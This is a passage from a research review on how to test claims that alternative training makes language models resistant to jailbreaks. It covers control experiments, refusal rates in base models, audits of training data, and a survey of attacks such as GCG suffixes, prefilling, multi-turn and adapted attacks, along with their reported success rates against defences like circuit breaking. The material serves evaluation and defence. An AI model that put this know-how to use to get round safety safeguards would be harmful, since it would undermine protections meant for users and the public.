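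The averages over all amounts of training are less clear. On GSM8K, ORPO had the lowest average ASR, at 6.8%, but supervised fine-tuning came second with 8.5%, ahead of inoculation prompting with 10.1%. On the other three datasets, every objective averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, with differences well within the margins of error. These figures don't support the claim by Vennemeyer and colleagues that supervised fine-tuning is consistently worse, though averaging could hide a difference that appears only late in training.

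The data also differed slightly between objectives. The team gave DPO and ORPO unsafe answers as examples to avoid, so ORPO's advantage might come partly from explicit safety content. These examples can't fully explain the advantage, because DPO had the same kind and did much worse than ORPO with longer training.

The cleanest comparison is between supervised fine-tuning with and without the KL penalty, since both use the same data. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the penalty slowed the growth of vulnerability in longer training, as expected if staying close to a safe model preserves its refusals. Yet the average ASR on GSM8K was higher with the penalty (11.5%) than without it (8.5%). The penalty applies only to the model's predictions on the training data, which contain no prompts that call for refusal, so it may do little to preserve refusals.

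## Which comparisons a claim needs

When a model resists jailbreaks after an unusual kind of training, that kind of training may not be the reason. The model might have resisted just as well beforehand, or any further training might have had the same effect. Each comparison in the table tests one of these explanations.

| Comparison | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| The untreated base model under the same attacks | The model already resisted |
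| The untreated model with a safety instruction or example refusals in its prompt | A prompt would have done as much as the training |
| The same amount of training on neutral text | Any training would have changed the model's style or weakened it enough to lower the ASR |
| The same data in another order | The content matters, but the sequence doesn't |
| Several training runs with different random seeds | One run got lucky |
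| A conventionally safety-tuned model of the same size and compute | Ordinary safety tuning would have worked as well |
| A strong dedicated defence, such as circuit breaking | An existing defence would have worked better |

The prompt-only comparison is the easiest to run and probably the most neglected. A system prompt alone made Pythia 12B refuse every harmful request, so researchers should try one before attributing a model's refusals to thousands of training examples.

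A neutral-text control for RLLM could use ten datasets of the same length and format as the originals, with stories about a gardener and questions about cooking. The datasets should keep the name Aligned AI, because the jailbreak prompts mention it. The versions of GPT-2 XL that De Guzman trained to fear ice cream or maximise paperclips are already close to this control. If those models also decline to kill humans under BetterDAN, the stories about evil and reform account for less of RLLM's jailbreak resistance.

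A good neutral control for Safety Reflection Pretraining would use the same labels in shuffled positions, so that they no longer match the text before them. This matters because regular interruptions might help a model change course whatever they contain. Adding hints mostly unrelated to safety greatly improved the model's resistance to prefilling.

One way to test a claim about the order of the training data is to change that order, as de Guzman did with version 7. Mixing all ten datasets together would test the claim more directly because it would remove the sequence.

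Running an attack 500 times on one model measures how much that model's answers vary, but not how much a second model trained by the same recipe would differ. If two such models typically differed by 15 points, the 16.8-point gap between versions 3 and 7 on BetterDAN would mean very little.

Repeating a training run is feasible at the sizes most of these studies use. Hugging Face trained two models of 1.8 billion parameters on different random samples of each web crawl for *FineWeb*, its 2024 report on a web dataset of 15 trillion tokens. The 192 models took a little over 60,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 310 hours each. These runs were short, at 27 billion tokens, but a few of them would give some idea of how much results normally vary between runs.

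### Why an untreated base model isn't a zero point

A base model's attack success rate can be far below 100% before anyone tries to make the model safe. The base models in *Base LLMs refuse too* refused about half of the harmful requests but only 3% of harmless ones, the same rate as the chat versions on harmless requests. The base models were therefore reacting to something about the harmful requests, not refusing at random.

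More recent work on other models gives similar results. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often three base models refused questions from BeaverTails and how often they complied with harmful requests from HarmBench. They also looked for the neurons responsible for refusing and switched them off.

| Base model | Refusals on BeaverTails | ASR on HarmBench | ASR with "refusal neurons" off |
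|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.0% | 48.4% | 91.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.2% | 32.7% | 88.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.6% | 42.1% | 88.1% |

To find these neurons, the team froze the model's weights and learned which neurons to keep. The search favoured a small set that would refuse harmful requests by itself, while the rest of the network would comply. Less than 1% of the neurons was enough. Switching off a random set of the same size raised the attack success rate (ASR) much less than switching off these neurons.

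Yu and colleagues conclude that base models already contain weak circuits for refusal, which safety tuning can build on. This is plausible, but choosing which neurons to keep is a kind of training, and the search rewarded the remaining network for complying. Some of the jump to about 90% could come from that reward rather than from removing something the base model normally used. The random set doesn't rule this out, because nobody optimised it.

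The refusal rates in the first column don't depend on this search. They vary by a factor of three on the same dataset, so a researcher can't use another model's rate as a baseline. Mistral-7B refused few requests but still had a low ASR, which suggests that many of its answers were neither refusals nor much help to an attacker, although the two columns use different questions.

A fair baseline also needs a prompt format in which the untreated model can at least answer harmless questions. When Kissane and colleagues gave the Gemma 2 9B base model the format meant for its chat version, it mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense, so they used a modified format in *Base LLMs refuse too*.

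RLLM has no such baseline. De Guzman ran BetterDAN 500 times on the original GPT-2 XL and published the answers, but his report gives only samples and no defence rate. The model says yes to killing in several samples, but it begins another by saying it won't kill anyone, and in one it answers both no and "I think so". The original model's defence rate is therefore probably above zero, and version 3's 68.8% could be a much smaller improvement than it looks. Scoring the 500 published answers by the same rules would be an easy way to check.

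### Chatbot text in web data

Some refusals in base models probably come from ordinary human writing. In the discussion of *Base LLMs refuse too*, one of the researchers guessed that people online very often write that they can't help because they don't know how. This would explain the incompetent refusals of LLaMA 1 7B.

The training data of newer models also contains a lot of text written by other models. Hugging Face counted seven words and phrases that ChatGPT often uses, such as "delve" and "as a large language model", in successive web crawls. Their frequency stayed roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply. This is weak evidence about refusals in particular, since people also write "delve" and only one or two of the phrases would normally appear in a refusal.

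There is much more AI text now than there was then. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million web pages from crawls between 2019 and 2026. It estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022, and that the share was growing by about eight percentage points a year. Most of this text is presumably advertising, articles and other ordinary writing, and the study doesn't count refusals or chatbot transcripts.

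Developers also add model-written text on purpose. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) call synthetic data a standard component of language-model training. Commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that Qwen2's developers had put instruction data into its pretraining, and that the "base" model could reliably follow a chat format. Calling such a model untreated is a bit misleading.

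Even a tiny share of refusals could matter. If chatbot refusals made up a hypothetical 0.001% of a 15-trillion-token dataset, that would be 150 million tokens, far more than most safety-tuning datasets contain. Li and colleagues trained their models on FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb, so their standard model may have been trained on refusals too.

### How to audit the training data

Before calling a model free of safety tuning, its developers should check what it has read at every stage. A reasonable audit would go as follows:

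1. List every dataset in the order of training, including the last part of pretraining, the instruction data and anything mixed in during later fine-tuning.
2. Record who or what wrote each dataset. If a model wrote it, record whether that model had gone through RLHF or safety tuning.
3. Search for stock refusals and chat transcripts, and count them separately for each dataset and crawl date.
4. Run the same search on web pages from before 2022. Matches there are mostly human writing, so they give a rough idea of how many later matches have nothing to do with chatbots.
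5. Have people or a classifier read a random sample, to find refusals that the search missed.
6. List the filters as well, since a developer can make a model safer by removing harmful text without adding a single refusal.

The random sample is important because refusals don't always use stock phrases. For example, a search for "As an AI" would miss much of RefuseWeb because Maini and colleagues varied who refuses.

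Outsiders often can't make these comparisons. *OLMo* (2024) points out that even for open models, developers often don't release the pretraining data or describe it in enough detail for others to reproduce it. The OLMo team released its own dataset, Dolma, and a tool for analysing such datasets, WIMBD. A model trained on Dolma would be a much better starting point for this research than one whose training history is undisclosed.

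GPT-2 XL is fairly easy to audit by comparison. It predates ChatGPT, so an audit can focus on de Guzman's ten datasets, especially the refusals in the last one.

If the pretraining data are secret, researchers can still support the weaker claim that they added no safety tuning themselves.

### Models with and without preference training

Many of the studies above compare a new method with supervised fine-tuning on refusals, which may be too easy a comparison. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, found that models trained for safety with RLHF or DPO were usually much harder to jailbreak with GCG than models given only supervised fine-tuning.

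The team used GCG to search for "triggers", suffixes of 20 tokens that had to work on 25 harmful AdvBench requests at once. They searched for three triggers per model and allowed up to 24 hours for each. A classifier called Llama-Guard judged the answers. Their measure was the change caused by the trigger,

ΔASR = ASR with the trigger − ASR without it,

with negative values counted as zero. This avoids crediting the attack with requests that the model would have answered anyway.

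The models with preference training included Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. For comparison, the team fine-tuned the Llama-2-7B base model in three ways. They trained DistilLlama2-7B on Llama2-7B-Chat's answers, Saferpaca-7B on everyday instructions and 2,000 safety examples, and SelfAlign-7B on answers that a base model had written by following a few human guidelines. They also attacked Vicuna-7B, an existing model trained to imitate ChatGPT.

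The table shows how often each model answered harmfully without a trigger, averaged over five benchmarks in the 2024 version of *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, and the published ΔASR after 100 steps of GCG.

| Model | Safety training | Harmful answers, no trigger | ΔASR after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | Includes preference optimisation | 0.0% | 0 |
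| Starling-7B-β | Includes preference optimisation | 1.0% | 0 |
| DistilLlama2-7B | Supervised only | 0.2% | 40 or more |
| Saferpaca-7B | Supervised only | 2.1% | 40 or more |
| SelfAlign-7B | Supervised only | 4.8% | 40 or more |
| Vicuna-7B | Supervised only | 12.0% | 40 or more |

DistilLlama2-7B refused direct requests about as reliably as the model it had copied, but GCG broke it within a few steps, so copying a model's refusals evidently doesn't copy its robustness. The larger Llama2-13B-Chat was also hard to break. Triggers optimised directly against it had an average ΔASR of only 4.0, and two of the three produced no harmful answers.

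This is evidence for the methods that research on alternatives tries to avoid. It also means a new method can beat supervised refusals and still be worse than ordinary practice. Li and colleagues trained their standard model only with supervised fine-tuning, the kind of training that left Meade and colleagues' models so easy to attack. SRP may well be better than a preference-tuned model too, but nobody has compared them.

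It's less clear that preference optimisation itself caused the difference. In the study's only matched pair, the team trained Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B on the same human-preference dataset, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DPO. Attacks broke both versions about equally fast. Meade and colleagues suspect that the model was too small or the data too limited for DPO to work well. That's possible, but Llama-2-Chat had also gone through extensive red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, which could explain much of its robustness.

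The system messages also differed between models. Llama-2-Chat and Starling ran with a long message that included instructions to avoid harmful content, while Vicuna's mentioned only helpfulness and politeness. This probably made Vicuna look worse. It can't easily explain the result for DistilLlama2, Saferpaca and SelfAlign, because the team trained all three with the same safety message as Llama-2-Chat.

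Preference-tuned models can also be jailbroken. Qi and colleagues broke Llama-2-7B-Chat with both GCG and prefilling. Still, a conventional baseline should start from the same base model, use similar compute and include both supervised refusals and preference optimisation.

### A two-by-two experiment

Most of the pretraining studies attack models that have also had safety tuning. To find out what the pretraining contributed, researchers need four models, covering ordinary and treated pretraining, each with and without safety tuning. The attack success rates below are invented to illustrate three possible results.

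| Pretraining | Safety tuning | Treatment works alone | Treatment needs safety tuning | Treatment replaces safety tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Treated | No | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Treated | Yes | 10% | 10% | 25% |

Call the four rates a, b, c and d, from top to bottom. The treatment's effect without safety tuning is b − a, and its effect with safety tuning is d − c. The joint effect, or interaction, is the difference between them:

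(d − c) − (b − a)

When the treatment works alone, it lowers the ASR by 20 points with or without safety tuning, and the interaction is zero. When it needs safety tuning, it has no effect alone but lowers the ASR by 20 points after safety tuning, so the interaction is −20. When it replaces safety tuning, it lowers the ASR by 50 points alone but by only 5 after safety tuning. The interaction is then +45, which means the effects of the two methods largely overlap.

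Suppose a study tests a treatment only on safety-tuned models, and the attack success rate (ASR) falls from 30% to 10%. The treatment might work alone or might need safety tuning, and the result doesn't show which. Only a treatment that works alone would support a claim about avoiding safety tuning.

Whether the two methods appear to interact also depends on whether researchers compare the rates by subtraction or division. In the invented case where the treatment works alone, it cuts the attack success rate from 80% to 60% without safety tuning and from 30% to 10% with it. Both drops are 20 percentage points, so the methods act independently by that measure. But the treatment removes a quarter of the successful attacks without safety tuning and two thirds with it, so in relative terms the methods reinforce each other. Papers should therefore report all four rates.

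The models without safety tuning still have to be able to follow instructions, or their failures to do so will look like refusals. All four models should get the same ordinary instruction data, with harmless examples in place of the safety examples where necessary. The attack also has to succeed often enough to reveal a difference between the models, which direct requests did not do against SafeLM after safety tuning.

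This experiment needs only two pretraining runs, because each pretrained model can be used for two separate rounds of fine-tuning. Repeating it with three random seeds would take six pretraining runs and twelve rounds of fine-tuning, which is a lot for a university group but not for a company.

Li and colleagues ran a two-by-two experiment on a different question, varying whether the judgements appeared in pretraining, post-training, both or neither. Under prefilling, adding judgements to pretraining raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 1.2 points when post-training had none and lowered it by 10.2 points when post-training had them too. The interaction is −11.4 points, so the pretraining judgements helped only in combination with those in post-training.

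The paper lists the model without any judgements under "no alignment", which is easy to misread because all four models had gone through ordinary safety tuning.

Maini and colleagues tested all four kinds of model, but they used different tests for the base models and the safety-tuned ones. Putting those ASRs into one table would mix the effect of safety tuning with the effect of changing the test.

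### Controls in each case

RLLM is unusual in lacking a comparison with an ordinary or untreated model, which nearly every other study included. The gaps listed are the ones that matter most for a claim about avoiding RLHF or safety tuning.

| Case | Untreated or ordinary model under the same tests | Other useful controls | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLLM (de Guzman) | Sample answers, but no defence rate | Same data in another order; more stories about an AI turning bad | Safety prompt alone; neutral text; repeated training; conventional tuning of GPT-2 XL |
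| SafeLM (Maini and colleagues) | Yes, trained on raw web text | Datasets added one by one; warning token added late | Jailbreaks without safety tuning; preference-tuned model; repeated pretraining |
| SRP (Li and colleagues) | Yes, trained on the same pages without judgements | Judgements in only one stage; SafeLM | Jailbreaks without safety tuning; shuffled labels; preference-tuned model |
| Filtered biology (O'Brien and colleagues) | Yes, trained on unfiltered data | Circuit breaking, with and without adversarial training; two filters; false biology | Conventionally safety-tuned model |
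| Text about well-behaved AI (Tice and colleagues) | Yes, but no jailbreaks | Text about badly behaved AI; documents added late; a system prompt; post-training with DPO | Jailbreaks; repeated pretraining |
| Rewards for confidence (Shen and colleagues) | Yes, the original chat models | Random and reversed rewards; DPO | The same training on a base model without safety tuning |
| Consistency training (Irpan and colleagues) | Yes, the original chat models | Refusals written by an older model | The same training on a base model without safety tuning |

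## Which attacks a test must include

Even with the right comparison models, a weak attack can make every model look safe, as direct requests did with SafeLM. How hard a test needs to be depends on who might attack the model, because someone typing into a chat window can do much less than someone who has downloaded the weights.

### Attacks in order of access

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. An attacker may see only the model's text, the text and the probabilities the model gives to possible tokens, or everything, including weights and gradients. Some services also let customers write the start of the model's answer or fine-tune the model, which lets them do some of what an attacker with the weights could do.

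The table lists the main attacks roughly in order of the access they need. Xu and colleagues measured the token counts, which are averages per harmful request, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Attack | Access needed | Usual budget | What it measures | What a pass doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | A prompt | One answer | Default refusals | Resistance to any disguise |
| Fixed role-play or other template | A prompt | About 900 tokens for a simple template | Whether refusals survive a known disguise | Resistance to a new one |
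| Automated rewriting | Many prompts and a second model | About 74,000 tokens for PAIR | Whether a search can find wording that works | Resistance to a better search or a skilled person |
| Repeated sampling | Many prompts | About 29,000 tokens for Best-of-N, which makes small random edits | How often rare failures happen | That rarer failures don't exist |
| Long or multi-turn conversation | A conversation | About 82,000 tokens for ActorBreaker | Whether refusals survive a gradual approach | Resistance to other routes through a conversation |
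| Optimised suffix | Token probabilities or weights | About 256,000 queries for a 20-token GCG suffix | Whether a search can force an agreeable opening | Resistance to readable prompts or a longer search |
| Prefilling | Control of the answer's opening | A few words, or dozens of different openings | Whether the model can stop once it has begun to comply | Resistance to other openings |
| Changes to activations | Weights | A short search per model or request | Whether a harmful ability is still present inside the model | That further training can't restore the ability |
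| Fine-tuning | Weights or a fine-tuning service | From ten examples to hundreds of millions of tokens | How much training it takes to undo the protection | Resistance to longer training or better data |

Attacks that need more access to the model don't always take more effort. Prefilling takes almost no effort, yet it was more effective than GCG against both Llama-2-7B-Chat and SafeLM. The most resource-intensive attack in the benchmark by Xu and colleagues was LLM-Adaptive, which uses token probabilities to improve a prompt. It used about 444,000 tokens per request but took only 11 minutes.

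No single attack can substitute for the others. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. LLM-Adaptive succeeded at least 91% of the time on six of the models and never on OpenAI's o1-mini. ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside a harmless-looking task, succeeded 68.5% of the time on o1-mini but never on Qwen2.5-Max. A benchmark that used either attack alone would have given o1-mini or Qwen2.5-Max a perfect score.

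Repeated sampling matters even when the attack itself is crude. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, it has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since some requests are much easier than others, but a test with one answer per request can easily miss these failures. The results of some attacks also vary widely. When Xu and colleagues generated ten ReNeLLM prompts for the same question, the results had an average standard deviation of 0.44, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a yes-or-no outcome.

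Multi-turn attacks are probably the most important omission from the studies of safety pretraining. ActorBreaker, which approaches its goal over several messages, succeeded 61% of the time on average and at least 25% of the time on every model. Xu and colleagues think such attacks work because safety data consist mostly of short, single-turn exchanges. SafeLM's refusal dialogues might help, or they might also be too short. We don't know, because the attacks on SafeLM and SRP described above were all single-turn.

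### When the model isn't a chatbot

A base model has no separate turns for a user and an assistant, so testers recast each harmful request as an unfinished text. JB-Completions, which the SafeLM team wrote and Li and colleagues reused, is a set of such texts. The same request can be easy or hard to resist depending on how much of the harmful text the prompt already contains.

A company can let chatbot users write prompts without letting them write any of the answer. But a base model processes everything as one text, so anyone who can prompt it can also supply the first words of an answer, which is called prefilling. A test of whether a base model resists even casual misuse should therefore include prefilling.

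An attacker can also use the context to give a base model a persona or examples to imitate, while a defender can use it to encourage refusals, as with Pythia 12B. Testers should therefore report results with a neutral context, with one that encourages refusal, and with one that encourages compliance. Otherwise, a base model's ASR may mostly reflect the tester's choice of context.

Optimised suffixes also need adjusting. GCG suffixes are usually optimised to produce an opening such as "Sure", which is natural for an assistant but odd in the middle of an article. If the attack fails against a base model, the tester should check that the target opening fit the text before crediting the model with robustness.

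### A ban on one word

Researchers often test a defence on a fixed set of attacks that worked on earlier models, which can be very misleading. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) showed this in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, where they tried to stop three chat models with seven billion parameters from writing the word "purple". They chose this task because nobody can dispute whether an answer breaks the rule.

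They generated 3,552 questions that might bring up the word and trained the models with DPO to prefer answers without it. They then added other defences to the trained models. One was adversarial training, which continued DPO on questions with GCG suffixes attached. The others processed the prompt by paraphrasing it, adding example refusals or rejecting improbable text. The table shows the range of defence rates across the three models.

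| Defence | Ordinary questions | GCG suffixes | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 100% | 3.5% or less | – |
| Adversarial training | 99.3–100% | 100% | 0–8.7% |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 100% | 99.6–100% | 10.2–37.5% |
| Example refusals in the prompt | 100% | 0–100% | 0–6.7% |
| Rejecting improbable text | 100% | 100% | 0–24.2% |

Kim and colleagues found that adversarial training failed when they optimised attack suffixes against the adversarially trained models. The defence had appeared perfect even against suffixes the models hadn't seen, but those suffixes had been optimised against the models as they were before adversarial training. One model resisted the new attack until they left its chat template out of the search.

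The defences did make attacks need more computation. For one model, GCG needed a 20-token suffix and 100 steps before any defensive training, more than 500 steps after DPO, and a 300-token suffix and 2,300 steps after adversarial training. An ASR measured at the end of a successful search doesn't show this increase, which might matter a lot against an attacker with little time.

If a defense only has to block a particular word, a filter that checks the finished answer for that word solves the problem completely. But real harm is much harder to check for. When Kim and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier as a filter, it rejected 64.3% of one model's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions.

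The "purple" experiment shows that success on a fixed set of attacks can be weak evidence of robustness, though banning the word is arguably an unnatural task. Models learn a lot about harm from pretraining, which may help refusals generalise, but nothing in ordinary text suggests that a colour is forbidden. An inexpensive way to compare filtering with later training would be to remove "purple" from the pretraining text and run the same attacks, although an attacker could still put the word in the prompt for the model to copy.

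### Attacks adapted to published defences

Nasr and colleagues adapted an attack to each of 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Their automated attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes prompts, scores the model's responses and uses the most promising prompts to improve the next batch. The team ran versions of this loop based on gradients, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

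Many of the 12 defences dealt with prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or website hijack a model working for someone else. Two dealt mainly with jailbreaks, namely RPO (a protective prompt produced by optimisation) and circuit breaking. The adapted attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against circuit breaking.

The result for circuit breaking is especially relevant because O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking as a strong comparison for data filtering. In the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, circuit breaking prevented about 90% of LLM-Adaptive's successes on each of two models. A defence can therefore look strong against a general-purpose attack and still fail completely against an attack tuned to it. Beating circuit breaking on a fixed set of jailbreaks isn't enough to show that a new training method is robust.

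People remain useful as attackers. On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans because only one of them had to succeed each time, but a real attacker also needs only one success.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, regardless of the effort required. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a day on a cluster of GPUs can defeat it. This is the right standard for a claim of security, but it's less helpful for choosing between two training methods that both fail eventually. For that comparison, researchers should also report how much effort each attack took.

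None of the 12 defences changed the pretraining data, so the results don't directly refute SafeLM or SRP. But they make it hard to trust either method if it has been tested only against attacks designed for other models. Removing knowledge is somewhat different, because an adapted attack would have to supply the missing facts, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

### The standard benchmarks

HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT all date from 2024 and are still widely used. HarmBench provides harmful requests for comparing automated attacks and a classifier for judging the answers. JailbreakBench adds fixed rules about what the attacker can do and a public collection of attack prompts, so that other researchers can repeat a test. StrongREJECT's main contribution is grading how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as whether the model refused.

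All three publish their requests, which makes results easy to check but lets developers train on the requests, deliberately or through web data. Xu and colleagues ran two extra experiments to see whether newer models did well on HarmBench only because they had seen it, and concluded that prior exposure couldn't fully explain the improvement. Anyone testing a method that rewrites harmful web pages should run the same check, since those pages may contain benchmark requests.

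The newest standard benchmark comes from the industry consortium MLCommons. Its trial version covered 39 models, and MLCommons reported that all of them did worse under attack than on its ordinary safety test. Maple, Yucel and colleagues published the first complete version in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026), with results for eight open-weight models.

They took 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, and gave them to each model both plainly and in disguised forms. They used 12 attacks, one of which they dropped from the results because of a scoring problem. They keep the attack prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. The main measure is the resilience gap:

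resilience gap = safe answers without an attack − safe answers under attack

with both terms expressed as percentages. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% on average, a gap of 7.57 points. The average hides a large difference between models. The three smaller ones had a mean gap of about 21 points, while the five larger ones averaged close to zero.

Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. They may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the disguised requests. The scoring system could also have misclassified their answers.

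The rate of unsafe answers to plain requests poorly predicted the rate under attack. Violent crime had the lowest rate for plain requests, 1.56%, but the largest increase under attack, 15.11 points. Role-play and template attacks worked best, with 35.7% unsafe answers, followed by attacks that put the request inside a structured format, with 32.8%. Encoded text and small changes to the wording were much less effective, at 12.0% to 14.9%. Maple and colleagues point out that a model may fail to decode an encoded request, which is a particular problem for tests of models as small as SafeLM.

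The benchmark covers only single-turn text prompts, with no prefilling, access to weights or fine-tuning. It also excludes all models with under a billion parameters and all base models, so it can't test the central claim of safety pretraining, that a model is safe before post-training.

### Changes in operating conditions

Xu and colleagues compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 judged attacks only by their success rate. Few examined whether an attack works consistently or transfers between models. Their own study is also incomplete because it excludes prefilling and fine-tuning attacks.

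Another gap is that most tests use a model in only one setting, with its default system prompt or none at all. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) prepared jailbreaks for 50 harmful requests in the default setting, then reused them unchanged after giving the model an ordinary system prompt. The five system prompts described personalities, such as conscientious or outgoing, and didn't mention safety.

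For 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful than the default setting did. The conscientious personality raised the attack success rate of LLM-Adaptive on Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58%. Personalities could also make attacks less successful, and one lowered the success rate of a different attack on Llama-3.1-8B from 54% to 2%. Without a jailbreak, the models never complied in any setting, so a test that used only direct requests would have missed the problem.

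The figure of 18 out of 21 is less impressive than it sounds, since the highest of five results will often exceed a sixth by chance. When Park and colleagues reworded the personality descriptions for one model, the standard deviation of the ASR was 4.5 to 7.9 points. Small increases therefore don't mean much, but a rise of 56 points is far too large for this variation to explain.

The tests also included roles that people had shared online. Against one model, an attack's ASR was 14% by default, but it rose by 50 points when the model was given the role of a philosophy tutor and fell by 10 when the role was a performance engineer. These are normal uses of a chatbot, so a company that tested only the default setting could badly misjudge the risk.

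Park and colleagues propose a measure of how stable the results are:

SSI = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the ASR across settings)

with the ASR written as a number between 0 and 1. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had similar default ASRs, 88% and 90%, but SSIs of 0.881 and 0.621. The measure needs care, because a model that always fails is very stable. Vicuna-7B had the highest SSI of the seven models, 0.977, since the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time in every setting. The ASR in the worst setting would be a more useful number to report.

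This kind of test would especially suit RLLM and the models trained on text about well-behaved AI, because their supposed advantage is a stable character, and an ordinary role prompt is a mild test of that.

### A minimum suite for each claim

"Robust to jailbreaks" is too vague to test. The suites proposed below test three more specific claims, each adding to the one before.

A model that resists casual misuse should withstand someone who tries a few jailbreaks found online and gives up. The test needs several hundred harmful requests, asked both directly and through public jailbreak templates. The templates should include role-play and structured formats, since those worked best in the MLCommons benchmark. Sampling ten answers per prompt and repeating the test under about five ordinary system prompts would be reasonable. Testing a base model requires text-completion versions of the requests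 and some prefilled answer openings.

Claiming that a model resists a determined user is much stronger. This attacker has days and perhaps some money, but works through the normal interface. The suite should add automated rewriting, hundreds of samples per request, multi-turn conversations, and long prompts with examples. It should also include suffixes optimised on the model's own weights, because an attacker might develop suffixes on a similar model, and they often transfer. If the service offers prefilling or fine-tuning, the test must include those too. At least one attack should come from skilled people who know exactly how the defence works.

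No system is likely to pass such a test if the testers have an unlimited budget. Davies reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that testers had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system they examined. But for some models, the time needed to find one had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The claim should therefore include the testers' budget.

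The research nonprofit FAR.AI mainly measures robustness by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes tests of 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 chosen with expert guidance. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost $58 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who combines techniques at random. Expertise increased the number of successful jailbreaks about tenfold for some models, so the real cost could be far lower.

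Researchers have no accepted threshold for how much resistance is enough. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* identifies the same gap for safeguards against biological misuse. Until a threshold exists, researchers should choose the budget before they run the attacks.

Someone who holds the weights can do all of this and also remove anything outside the model, including filters, chat templates and special decoding such as SafeBeam, so the suite should run the model without them. It should add prefilling with dozens of openings, changes to activations, and fine-tuning on both harmless and harmful data. Fine-tuning should cover several learning rates and run for thousands of steps, because a single badly chosen setting can make a model look robust. For methods that remove knowledge, the attacker should also be able to supply relevant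 documents. A good measure to report would be how much training it takes to break the model, compared with how much it takes to teach the same behaviour to a model that never had it.

### Where the existing tests fall

The table places the main cases on this scale. The third column gives the claim that the tests address, whether or not the model did well.

| Case | Attacks tried | Claim addressed | Most useful missing attack |
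|---|---|---|---|
| RLLM | Three role-play templates, two with a supplied opening | Casual misuse, in part | Requests for dangerous help |
| SafeLM | Text completions, few-shot prompts on a filtered version, GCG, prefilling, fine-tuning | All three, in part | A suffix that also keeps the warning token improbable |
| SRP | Text completions, GCG, prefilling, fine-tuning | All three, in part | Forged "Safe" judgements against the web-trained model |
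| Filtered biology | Example questions, GCG, changes to activations, fine-tuning, supplied passages | Someone who holds the weights, for one kind of knowledge | Skilled people with a search engine |
| Text about well-behaved AI | Fine-tuning, but no jailbreaks | None | Direct harmful requests |
| Rewards for confidence | 20 jailbreak methods; GCG, PAIR and random search against each model | A determined user, in part | Multi-turn conversations and prefilling |
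| Consistency training | Fixed jailbreaks | Casual misuse | Attacks optimised against the finished model |

SafeLM and SRP have faced the widest range of attacks, mostly because Li and colleagues tested both. SafeLM's results under prefilling rule out the claim about weight-holders. They also rule out the claim about determined users for any service that allows prefilling. SRP's results under fine-tuning without the company's help rule out the claim about weight-holders too.

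The tests of the filtered biology models come closest to a proper test against an attacker who holds the weights. Training with rewards for confidence has the best results against optimised attacks, although those models already had safety tuning. None of the seven cases meets the full standard for a determined user, because none included skilled human attackers who knew the defence. Such a test would be fairly easy to arrange for the models with public weights, and the "purple" experiment suggests that even a small team could learn a lot from trying.

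## How to score attacks and verify a claim

The same attacks on the same model can produce very different results depending on how harmful answers are identified. In the experiments on rewards for confidence, the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a defence rate of 37% when scored by a script that looked for refusal phrases, and 95% when scored by a judge model.

### From refusal phrases to usable answers

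The simplest judge is a script that searches each answer for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Anyone can reproduce its results exactly, but it also counts gibberish, changes of subject and unusually worded refusals as successes. Moderation classifiers detect harmful language instead. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that an answer can contain toxic language without fulfilling the request, and that a harmful answer can use neutral language.

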